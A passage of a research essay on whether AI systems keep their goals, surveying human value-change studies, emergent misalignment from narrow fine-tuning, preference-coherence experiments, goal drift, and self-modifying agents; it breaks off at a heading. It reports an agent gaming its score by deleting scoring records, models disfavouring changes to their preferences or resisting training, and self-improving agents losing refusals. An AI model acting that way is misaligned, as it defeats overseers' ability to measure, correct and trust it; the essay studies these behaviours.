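The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a different problem, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. A man scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to change by 15 points, but doesn't know in which direction. His future score is equally likely to be 35 or 65, so his best single prediction is 50. The researchers would then record that he expects no change. The same error could occur with someone who expects her values to change but doesn't know how.

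To get around this, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to. Again, people expected less change than others remembered. In another study, they asked whether people's favourite music, food, holiday and hobby, and their best friend, had changed or would change. Those questions also have a version of Ellenberg's problem. If each of the five has a 40% chance of changing, a person should expect two changes, but "the same" is still the best guess for each one.

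*Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) compared 2,390 Americans' predictions of their future life satisfaction with what they reported nine years later. Only 36% had expected too little change, while 38% were about right and 26% had expected too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) defended their claim using the average size of the changes, regardless of direction. People had predicted an average change of 0.82 points on an eleven-point scale, and the actual average was 0.97. Both results can be true, because a minority who are badly wrong can pull the average down, but neither is about values.

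More recently, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and compared the answers with surveys that had followed 166,971 people. Respondents thought personality changed less than almost any other characteristic, but in the surveys it changed about as much as characteristics like income and self-esteem, and often more. This supports part of Quoidbach and colleagues' claim, although respondents were judging the average person, not predicting their own values. It is still plausible that people underestimate how much their values will change, but the evidence doesn't establish by how much.

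### Change that people choose

A woman who finds opera dull but wishes she loved it can buy a season ticket and read about the composers. In Frankfurt's terms, she is acting on a second-order desire. She is trying to change what she values because of something she already wants, so her case is consistent with the finality argument. But she doesn't fully control the result, and may come to love the company of other opera-goers while still finding the singing dull.

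Someone who emigrates, perhaps for a better job, may come to want different things without having chosen to. Lake and colleagues cite studies that found changes in adults' values after emigration, other life-changing events and major crises. These changes are evidence against a forecast that intelligent agents will keep their goals, but not against the claim that a rational agent wouldn't *choose* to change them.

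Psychologists have some evidence that people rarely want to change their values. According to *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, people regard even their less important values as desirable, so they are satisfied with their values and aren't motivated to change them. This is roughly what we would expect if the finality argument were right. The same may also be true of people who have never thought about whether to change their values.

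A new way of life may strengthen the values that led a person to choose it. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes a study in which researchers surveyed police trainees in England before their training and again nine months later. The results suggested that people who already consider a value important are more likely to develop it further in a setting that encourages it.

People's values might also change because they conflict with each other. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (2025) followed 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples, and found that if their values fitted Schwartz's circle poorly at the start, those values tended to change more later. A girl who cares equally about excitement and security might gradually settle on one of them. This would be a little like Omohundro's traveller giving up one of his circular preferences, although valuing two things that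 are hard to combine is not irrational in the way circular preferences are. Some of the effect could come from children who answered carelessly, since their answers would look incoherent at first and different later.

These surveys didn't record whether people had reflected on their values, so they can't test Müller and Cannon's claim that reflection leads people to revise them. Everyday experience is still the best evidence for that claim. It is reasonable evidence that people sometimes revise their values after reflection, but it doesn't show how often they do or how much the reflection contributed.

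### From people to machines

If a final goal is just something an agent pursues for its own sake, the runner is a counterexample to the claim that no intelligent agent can acquire a new final goal. There are probably millions of similar cases.

The claim that every intelligent agent would revise its goals needs much more support. Billions of people have lived, but they all belong to one species, so they are close to a single sample of the possible kinds of intelligence. Even among people, the values that matter most to someone tend to change least, which would be odd if general intelligence steadily undermined them.

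We also can't tell from people's experience in which direction a machine's goals would change. The young Dutch people came to care more about the welfare of others, which might encourage someone who expects intelligence to bring moral insight, but they also came to care more about their own security. Leijen and colleagues suggest that maturing and becoming parents may explain some of these changes, and a machine might do neither. The changes were smaller in each older generation and negligible in the oldest, although people presumably keep learning about the world after thirty.

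A person also can't edit her values directly. She can only take up a practice, move to another country or wait, which are all slow and uncertain. We therefore don't know what people would do if they could edit their values as a self-modifying program might. Many would probably refuse to change the values they care about most, as Gandhi does, while Frankfurt's addict would delete his craving immediately. A machine might do either, depending on whether it had desires it would rather not have.

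## Experiments on whether language models keep their goals

A simple chess program that can rewrite itself can find its goal in the line of code that scores a win, but a language model has no such line. Its developers train it first to predict text and then to give the kinds of answers people want. They write an objective for each stage, but those objectives are in the training software, not in the finished model. The model consists of billions of weights, and nobody knows how to read a final goal from them. Users then add goals in ordinary words, such as "fix this bug", which the model may or may not follow.

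Researchers have to infer a model's goal from its behaviour, or from measurements inside the network while it runs. This makes it hard to apply the finality argument, which relies on three assumptions: that an agent has a definite goal, that the goal is separate from the agent's abilities, and that the agent will defend it. Experimenters have tested the first assumption by making models choose between pairs of outcomes, the second by training models in one narrow skill and checking how they behave elsewhere, and the third by pressing models to abandon an assigned task.

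### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of examples in which a user asked for code and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), its answers expressed willingness to kill people and a goal of taking over the world. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

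The factory program from earlier sections stores its goal separately from its abilities, so it could install faster software and keep its paperclip goal, unless the software had a bug. A language model has no separate place for its goal, so training it to code might change the goal too, even without a bug.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports controls that complicate this interpretation. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational. Learning to write flawed code was therefore not enough to change the model's conduct, and the purpose implied by the examples seems to have mattered too.

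The effect was also rarer than the best-known figures suggest. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the original rates as roughly 20% of answers for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. But the 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

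Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models with publicly available weights. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, had each model complete each one three times, and used another language model to score the results. They compared every model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to account for damage that any fine-tuning might do. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", and the copy trained on insecure code continued with "track them down and confront them with a gun".

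GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 other models did so in both of their training runs, and three more did in one of their two runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training, and found that on average a model had learned 93% of the coding task before its other behaviour got worse. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o, so they trained it with much smaller adjustments to its weights, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

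In those cases, the skill and the change in conduct were largely separable, but not when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 models to give reckless medical advice. All of them became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of the skill. That isn't very surprising, since learning to endanger patients is close to learning what the test measures.

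A broader comparison by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, covers eight models and 13 sets of training examples. It measures eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and leaves out test questions on the subject of the training. If a model behaves badly in a share r of its answers before training and r′ afterwards, its score is

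(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the fraction of the possible worsening that actually happened. A model that deceives in 50% of cases before training and 75% afterwards scores 0.5.

The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect, so the bad answers caused most of the change. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect only in models with over 200 billion weights. The two results may be compatible, because Domingues and colleagues' largest model has 70 billion weights and many of their training sets don't involve code. On average, their models gave essentially no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions after training on insecure code.

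Some of the scores are hard to interpret. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, so part of its apparent misalignment may come from damage to its abilities. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because the training method applied to less of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set of examples, and another run might have given a different result.

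### Whether the fine-tuned models have a new goal

A model that says it wants to take over the world might have acquired that goal, or it might only say so occasionally. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had clearly desirable answers, and asked a model each one 20 times. Another language model then sorted the answers into positions that a single agent could not sincerely hold at the same time.

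The effective number of positions summarizes the result. It is 1 if all 20 answers agree and 2 if they split evenly between two incompatible positions. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. In the narrowly fine-tuned models, the number was about 1.1 to 2.3 times as high.

GPT-4.1 identified itself the same way all 20 times it was asked to describe itself, but after training on insecure code it gave five incompatible identities. Another model, trained on facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, often gave a Hitler-like answer to "Who are you?", but was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" Graham and colleagues conclude that this model mentions Hitler and Nazi ideas in any context, rather than having a coherent Hitler persona.

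These results test whether a model's goal is definite, and these models do badly, so the finality argument barely applies to them. Most of them did as well as before on a school mathematics test, but the two least consistent scored lower, by 16 percentage points for the model trained on insecure code and 20 for one trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. Some of these two models' inconsistency may therefore come from a loss of ability.

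Narrow training may itself cause the confusion. When Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary examples into the training of two models with politically slanted views on economics, the models became as consistent as the original model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites other researchers' similar objection that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic substitute for how companies train models. A model that acquired a bad goal during full-scale training might hold it much more consistently than any of these models.

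### Looking for a goal inside the network

As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to a concept. They can also strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model runs, which they call steering. If steering changes the model's answers, the pattern is at least part of what produces them.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four models before and after training that made them misaligned. The training strengthened patterns linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened patterns linked to being an assistant. Steering a single pattern made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents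 for the origin of these patterns and found stories about villains and domination.

This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned from its training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried to prevent this by giving a model more text about well-behaved AI, but the model still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, as did the three others in the study.

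A character isn't quite a goal, though, because an actor can play a villain convincingly even if there is no outcome the villain would choose over all others. For the finality argument, a researcher would need to find something that ranks outcomes and governs what the model does.

*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that seems to represent how good something is. The researchers trained 50 models to prefer particular words. The preferred word produced the strongest response along this direction in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. But steering the models along the same direction also changed how confident they sounded and how often they backtracked in their reasoning. A strong response could therefore mean that the model favours an outcome, or only that its answer is going well.

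Other researchers doubt how stable these measurements are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence for consistent internal signs of emergent misalignment. At first, a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect turned out to depend on the length of the answers in the training examples. After equalizing the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

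Engineers can now change a model's behavior by steering it from the inside, which is progress. But they still can't find the part of a network that corresponds to "maximize paperclips" and check whether it is the same after an update.

### Choosing between A and B

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred a model's goal from its choices. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and required each model to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options swapped and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

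People sometimes choose inconsistently between nearly equal options, and so do models. Mazeika and colleagues therefore gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much its utility seems to fluctuate from one choice to the next. The predicted probability that a model chooses x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the standard function for converting such a gap into a probability. If x is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If one set of utilities predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent in this sense.

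Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, the probability of circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller, was less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately for larger models. These results are evidence that a large model's preferences are more than a collection of unrelated opinions.

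Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models favour keeping their preferences. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 3 to a new vaccine and 1 to a free holiday. The researchers would add a third outcome, a future in which the model prefers the holiday to the vaccine. The severity of this reversal is the difference between the two utilities, 3 − 1 = 2. They measured how a model's utility for such futures varied with severity.

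The larger the model, the more it tended to rate severe reversals below mild ones. The finality argument predicts this pattern, because an agent judging by its current preferences loses most if the strongest of them change. Mazeika and colleagues add that the result doesn't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

A simpler explanation may be that the model was trained to reject dreadful things. A severe reversal usually describes an AI that prefers something dreadful to something good, so such a model might rate the description low even if it had no tendency to protect its own preferences. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could describe the same reversal happening to another AI and check whether the model rates it higher.

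### Criticism of forced choices

Forcing a model to choose can also create a preference where there was none. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. But Graham and colleagues report that when another team offered GPT-4o a neutral option in similar comparisons, it chose that option every time. The original answers may have come from weak associations with country names. These could be consistent enough to produce a ranking, even if the model would choose a neutral option when offered one.

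According to Graham and colleagues, models that choose A over B often fail to choose an improved version of A over B. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models made coherent choices about the economic content of their options, but that the order of the options and the other options available also affected their choices. Mazeika and colleagues swapped A and B, which averages out the effect of order but not the effect of the other options.

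*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether these rankings matter. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the forced choices on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, using outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, so the coherent rankings also appear in newer models. They didn't repeat the test of reversed preferences.

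They then gave the models writing tasks, including essays and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. If the ranking reflected something the model was trying to bring about, it should have written better for the outcomes it ranked high.

The models did not do measurably better work when a high-ranked outcome was at stake. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake, and preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models were capable of better work, because 76.8% of the time judges preferred the models' work when the prompt urged them to do well.

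The models wrote *worse* when the prize money would go to a harmful cause, with their work preferred in only 40.5% of cases, so they didn't ignore the sponsor entirely. This is some evidence against the idea that they ignored the prize because they didn't treat the sponsor as real. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that companies had probably trained models to oppose, so the worse writing may reflect that training more than a general ranking of outcomes.

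*Utility Engineering* found that models' free choices often matched their utilities, so the rankings aren't confined to questions with two options. But these choices, such as naming a favourite painting, are still close to answers on a questionnaire. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies choices between real tasks, cites work that found only moderate coherence in what models do, as opposed to what they say they prefer. A model could give coherent answers about having its preferences changed and then do something unrelated to those answers when it had the chance to change them.

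### Keeping to an assigned goal

Experiments on goal drift measure what a model does over a long task rather than how it answers a questionnaire. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before anything else, to assign a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. This goal was incompatible with maximizing profits in the simulation, so each purchase served one or the other.

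As the simulation went on, the model received emails and news articles that argued for the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of money it put into the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure. If it invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with pressure, its drift was 0.2. They ran every test 20 times with different random choices of messages and stocks.

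They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. With an ordinary system prompt, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the assigned goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make profits. The two more capable models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drifted more when assigned the profit goal. When the prompt emphasized that the assigned goal was the model's only one, drift almost disappeared.

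In a harder test, each model had instructions to pursue profits for a while so that it could cut emissions later, and then to switch to cutting emissions. All the models drifted more after longer periods of pursuing profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, though after the longest periods it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held.

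These experiments test whether an agent keeps pursuing its assigned goal under pressure. But that goal may not be the model's final goal. The emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which companies train models to show. A model that starts pursuing profits because pensioners need the money may be following a disposition from its training that takes priority over the prompt. In that case, it has dropped only an instrumental goal, which is consistent with the finality argument.

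A model might also simply continue whatever it has been doing. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's earlier replies with nonsense. The more nonsense they used, the more the models drifted afterwards. Filling the same space with one repeated word had much less effect, so text length alone didn't explain the drift. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

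Newer models did better, with one large exception. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a clear prompt to maximize profits, all the newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

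Each newer model then received the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from the goal, and took over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. Some of the failures may have been misunderstandings, because GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt made clear that the goal applied to stocks the fund already held.

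In another test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profits for 15 steps and then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximizing profits.

A tendency to continue the pattern in the record explains this result better than goal preservation does. It also explains why Qwen3-235B, given the same profit goal, abandoned it when it took over from GPT-4o mini. An agent that was defending profits should have defended them both times. A tendency to continue the pattern would be just as likely to preserve a mistake as a goal.

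The models drifted less when they managed the queue in a simulated emergency room. Only Qwen3-235B remained clearly off course there after taking over from a drifting agent. Menon and colleagues suggest that this task may have been simpler. Real assignments can also run much longer than either simulation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes tests in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. These runs are more than 100 times as long as Arike and colleagues' longest. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of errors, from which it rarely recovered. The survey treats goal drift as a separate problem and says it can arise when software compresses an agent's record to save space and silently loses part of it.

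### When experimenters make the change

In the fine-tuning studies, the experimenters chose the examples and ran the training, and the model had no chance to refuse. The model didn't modify itself, so these studies can't refute the claim that a rational agent would never *choose* to change its goal.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models about changes to their preferences, but the answers led to no changes. The goal-drift simulations come a little closer to self-modification, because the record a model reads before each action includes its own earlier actions. However, the experimenters wrote the messages that pushed the model away from its goal, and sometimes also gave it another model's record. The simulations tested only goals assigned in a prompt. Arike and colleagues mention research on goals that come from training, which found that some models act to keep their values from being trained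 away.

A closer test of the finality argument would let a model decide whether to accept a change to itself and tell it accurately what the change would do. Before making the offer, the experimenters would need evidence of the model's goal from many kinds of behaviour, and preferably from its activations too. They would also need to offer changes that improved its abilities without affecting its goal, since a model that refused every change might only be cautious.

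An agent that edits its own code or weights may not have such accurate information. If it chose its own training examples to become a better programmer, it could unintentionally become misaligned in other ways. Experienced researchers still can't reliably predict which models will change in this way. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's activations before narrow training partly predicted how aligned its answers were afterwards. An agent with access to its own activations might use such a forecast to reject harmful training examples, but only if it already had a goal definite enough to judge the forecast by.

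## Systems built to modify themselves

In the experiments on language models, people made the changes without input from the models. Since 2025, several research groups have built agents that rewrite parts of themselves without a person writing each change. Few of these agents choose a rewrite as the finality argument describes, by working out how it would serve their present goal. Usually the agent proposes a rewrite, and the rewritten agent's score on a test written by the researchers determines whether the rewrite is carried into later versions.

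### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped this requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They argue that in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will help without making restrictive assumptions about the system. For example, a new testing tool would seem to help a coding agent, but a tool that suits one project may confuse the agent on another. Their system therefore tries each change and measures the result. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it does not guarantee that a successor that did well on 60 tasks will do well on the next one.

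The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. This agent is the first entry in an archive. The system then repeats a cycle, 80 times in the main experiments:

1. A selection rule picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that have high scores and few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance.
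2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a child. The parent also stays in the archive as it was.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most successful children attempt further tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

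The best agent on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, descended from two agents that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both ancestors.

The score on part of SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, and the score on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents could edit a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, and they made several attempts at a problem and picked the best. The language model's weights never changed, so all the improvement came from the scaffold. The improvement also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system hadn't used during its run. With that model, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

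A goal could be in three places in this system: the instructions in the scaffold, the weights of the language model, and the benchmark together with the selection rule. The agent can edit only the instructions. If an agent replaced its instruction to solve programming problems with one to write poems, its written goal would change, but it would score close to zero on the benchmark and rarely become a parent. The archive as a whole would keep producing better programmers. This process is more like breeding dogs than like an agent deciding whether to change its own goals, since an agent's opinion of a rewrite affects what it proposes but not which of its offspring do well.

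### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system to reduce cases where the language model falsely reported using a tool. They scored each agent on how well it prevented these reports, with a maximum score of 2. One agent reached 1.67 by reducing the false reports. Another reached 2 after only two rewrites without solving the problem, because its code no longer kept the records used to calculate the score, even though its instructions had told it to leave those records alone. A rule that selects agents by score alone would choose the second agent.

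It isn't clear that the agent was trying to cheat. The researchers had hidden the scoring code, so the rewrite may have been careless tidying that happened to raise the score. But they also report that agents more often raised the score without solving the problem when they could see the checks, which suggests that some rewrites were meant to raise it.

Either way, the measure of success did not change. The case resembles the factory agent that jams its output gauge, except that nobody knows whether this agent wanted a high reading. It also shows a weakness of testing, compared with proof, that a larger sample would not fix. Schmidhuber's machine could make the same mistake if its designers put the wrong utility function into its axioms, but it would have to reason about that function explicitly.

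### SEAL

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, which, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, changes its model's weights. Given a passage of text, the model writes a list of statements that follow from it. An ordinary training program then uses these statements to adjust the weights. The researchers call the statements a self-edit, and in some tasks a self-edit also includes settings such as the learning rate.

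The model had to learn to write useful self-edits. In each round of training, it wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers applied each self-edit to the model separately, then asked the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text. They then trained the model to write more self-edits like the ones that had worked best.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
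|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after two rounds of learning | 47.0% |

In a second test, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, for instance by rotating or reflecting the examples. Of its self-edits, 72.5% led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before it practised writing them. The test had only eight puzzles, though, and the researchers had picked ones they knew the model could solve with the right settings. The best settings people had found solved all eight.

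The model in SEAL can't predict how a self-edit will change it. It is given the passage but not its own weights, and it learns which self-edits work because the researchers test them and reward the successful ones. Unlike Gandhi, who knows what the pill would do to him, a model in this position would have to try many self-edits, on itself or on copies, before it could tell which ones to refuse.

Some self-updates also cause unintended losses. When Zweiger and colleagues had a model update itself on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse. An update that damages old knowledge might also damage a disposition, such as declining to help with a crime, but tests about facts and puzzles can't detect that.

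The researchers wrote the questions, the reward and the procedure that turns notes into new weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, observes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but it too limits the model to writing training data and settings. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a later version could write its own test questions, so it could learn from texts that come without questions. The model would then help set its own measure of success, and might learn to ask itself easy questions.

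### Rewriting the procedure for rewriting

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent cannot edit the prompt that asks a parent to propose a feature. This works for programming because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting its own code, which would not be true of an agent that got better at poetry. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the part that does the task and the part that writes the changes into one program, which can edit both. The second part starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code.

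Its agents learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and to write reward functions that train a simulated robot. On new papers, the typical best agent was right 71% of the time, compared with 63% for a reviewing program that other researchers had built by hand. The first agent scored 0%, mainly because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning that format.

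To test whether the rewriting itself had improved, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved agents from these runs to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They froze the part that writes changes and let it produce new graders for 50 iterations. The original version typically made no progress, while the evolved version produced graders that scored 0.630. When the researchers moved only the part that writes changes, the gain was 0.620, and when they moved only the part that does tasks, it was 0.100. So the agents had become better at improving agents, although some of the advantage may again have come from handling formats.

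A formula still determines which agents get to have offspring. Each agent receives the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the agent's score, m is the average score of the three best agents in the archive, and n is the number of working children it already has. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight. Suppose the three best agents score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so m is 0.4. If the best of them has four children, its weight is 0.73 / 5, or about 0.15. If the third has none, its weight is about 0.27, so the system picks it nearly twice as often. This formula is the nearest thing in the system to a utility function for successors, and in the main experiments no agent could touch it. The agents also couldn't edit the evaluator, the tasks or the underlying language model. The researchers kept these fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation,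 and to make runs comparable. They add that every system anyone has built has some fixed boundary, as Perrier also argues.

Other successors move the boundary between what can change and what stays fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how productive all its descendants are. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an outer loop rewrites agents that do AI research, including how each agent chooses among its own candidate solutions. The rule for choosing among the agents stays fixed.

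The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes furthest because, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), it evolves the agents and their evaluators together, so the measure of success changes during the run. This makes progress hard to measure. If the first evaluator gives an early agent 60 points and a later evaluator gives a later agent 80, the agent may have improved, or the standard may have changed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) states more generally that a benchmark can miss drift even if it records every update, because the criterion that selects the updates may have changed too. An engineer could guard against this by also scoring the later agents with the first evaluator.

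| System | What it may edit | What stays fixed | Who sets the measure of success | Where a goal could sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold, including tools and prompts | Weights, benchmark, selection rule | Researchers | Prompts, weights, selection rule |
| SEAL | Its weights, through training data and settings it writes | Training procedure, test questions, reward | Researchers | Weights, reward |
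| Hyperagents | Its scaffold, including the part that writes changes | Weights, tasks, evaluator and, in the main experiments, selection rule | Researchers | Prompts, stored notes, weights, selection rule |
| AI research agents | Their code, including how they choose among candidate solutions | Benchmark and rule for choosing among agents | Researchers | Agent code, outer selection rule |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents and evaluators, which evolve together | No single evaluator | Evaluators that change during the run | Agents, evaluators, whatever selects the evaluators |

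Self-rewriting may not be worth the trouble. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatically evolved scaffolds did not consistently beat giving an agent more computing time per problem on the same budget. It also describes STOP, an earlier system whose results improved over successive rewrites with GPT-4 but got worse with weaker models. If extra computing time works as well, engineers have less reason to let agents rewrite themselves, and what happens to the agents' goals becomes a less pressing question.

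### Losing caution while improving

All these systems measure how well an agent does its tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to unscored behaviour as agents improve themselves. It uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in ways the designers didn't intend, and looks for it in agents that update their memory, workflow, weights or tools.

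The largest effect on a cautious agent came from memory. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use, with no change to its weights. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% when given those strategies. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

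The second case began with a much less cautious agent. An optimizing program rearranged the agent's workflow (its sequence of calls to the language model) to raise its score on programming tasks. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. This looked harmless, but the workflow tended to favor more detailed answers, which are often more dangerous when the request is harmful.

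Agents that trained on tasks they made up for themselves also became less safe, though gradually. One model became steadily less safe over 200 steps, even though its training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent for operating a computer stopped avoiding phishing websites. Its frame of reference, meaning what it treats as relevant, may have narrowed.

On average, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of test cases, but the researchers didn't compare this with an earlier, safer state of the same agents, so the figures for tools aren't evidence of change.

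*SEABench* (2026) objects that the study doesn't establish that self-evolution, rather than chance or some other factor, caused the failures. Chance is a poor explanation for the coding agent's failures, because a refusal rate of 99.4% implies a sample of at least 150 or so requests. But any long text about programming might have made the model less careful, and this is harder to rule out because the researchers compared an agent with stored strategies in its prompt to one without them. Giving the model equally long notes from someone else would help distinguish this effect from that of self-evolution.

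When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. The old disposition was evidently still in the weights, and deleting the memories should bring back most of it. Self-training is more worrying in this respect because there are no memories to delete. Extra safety training raised the rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75% in the one self-trained model they tried to repair, still below its rate before self-training.

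### Whether the refunds are a new goal

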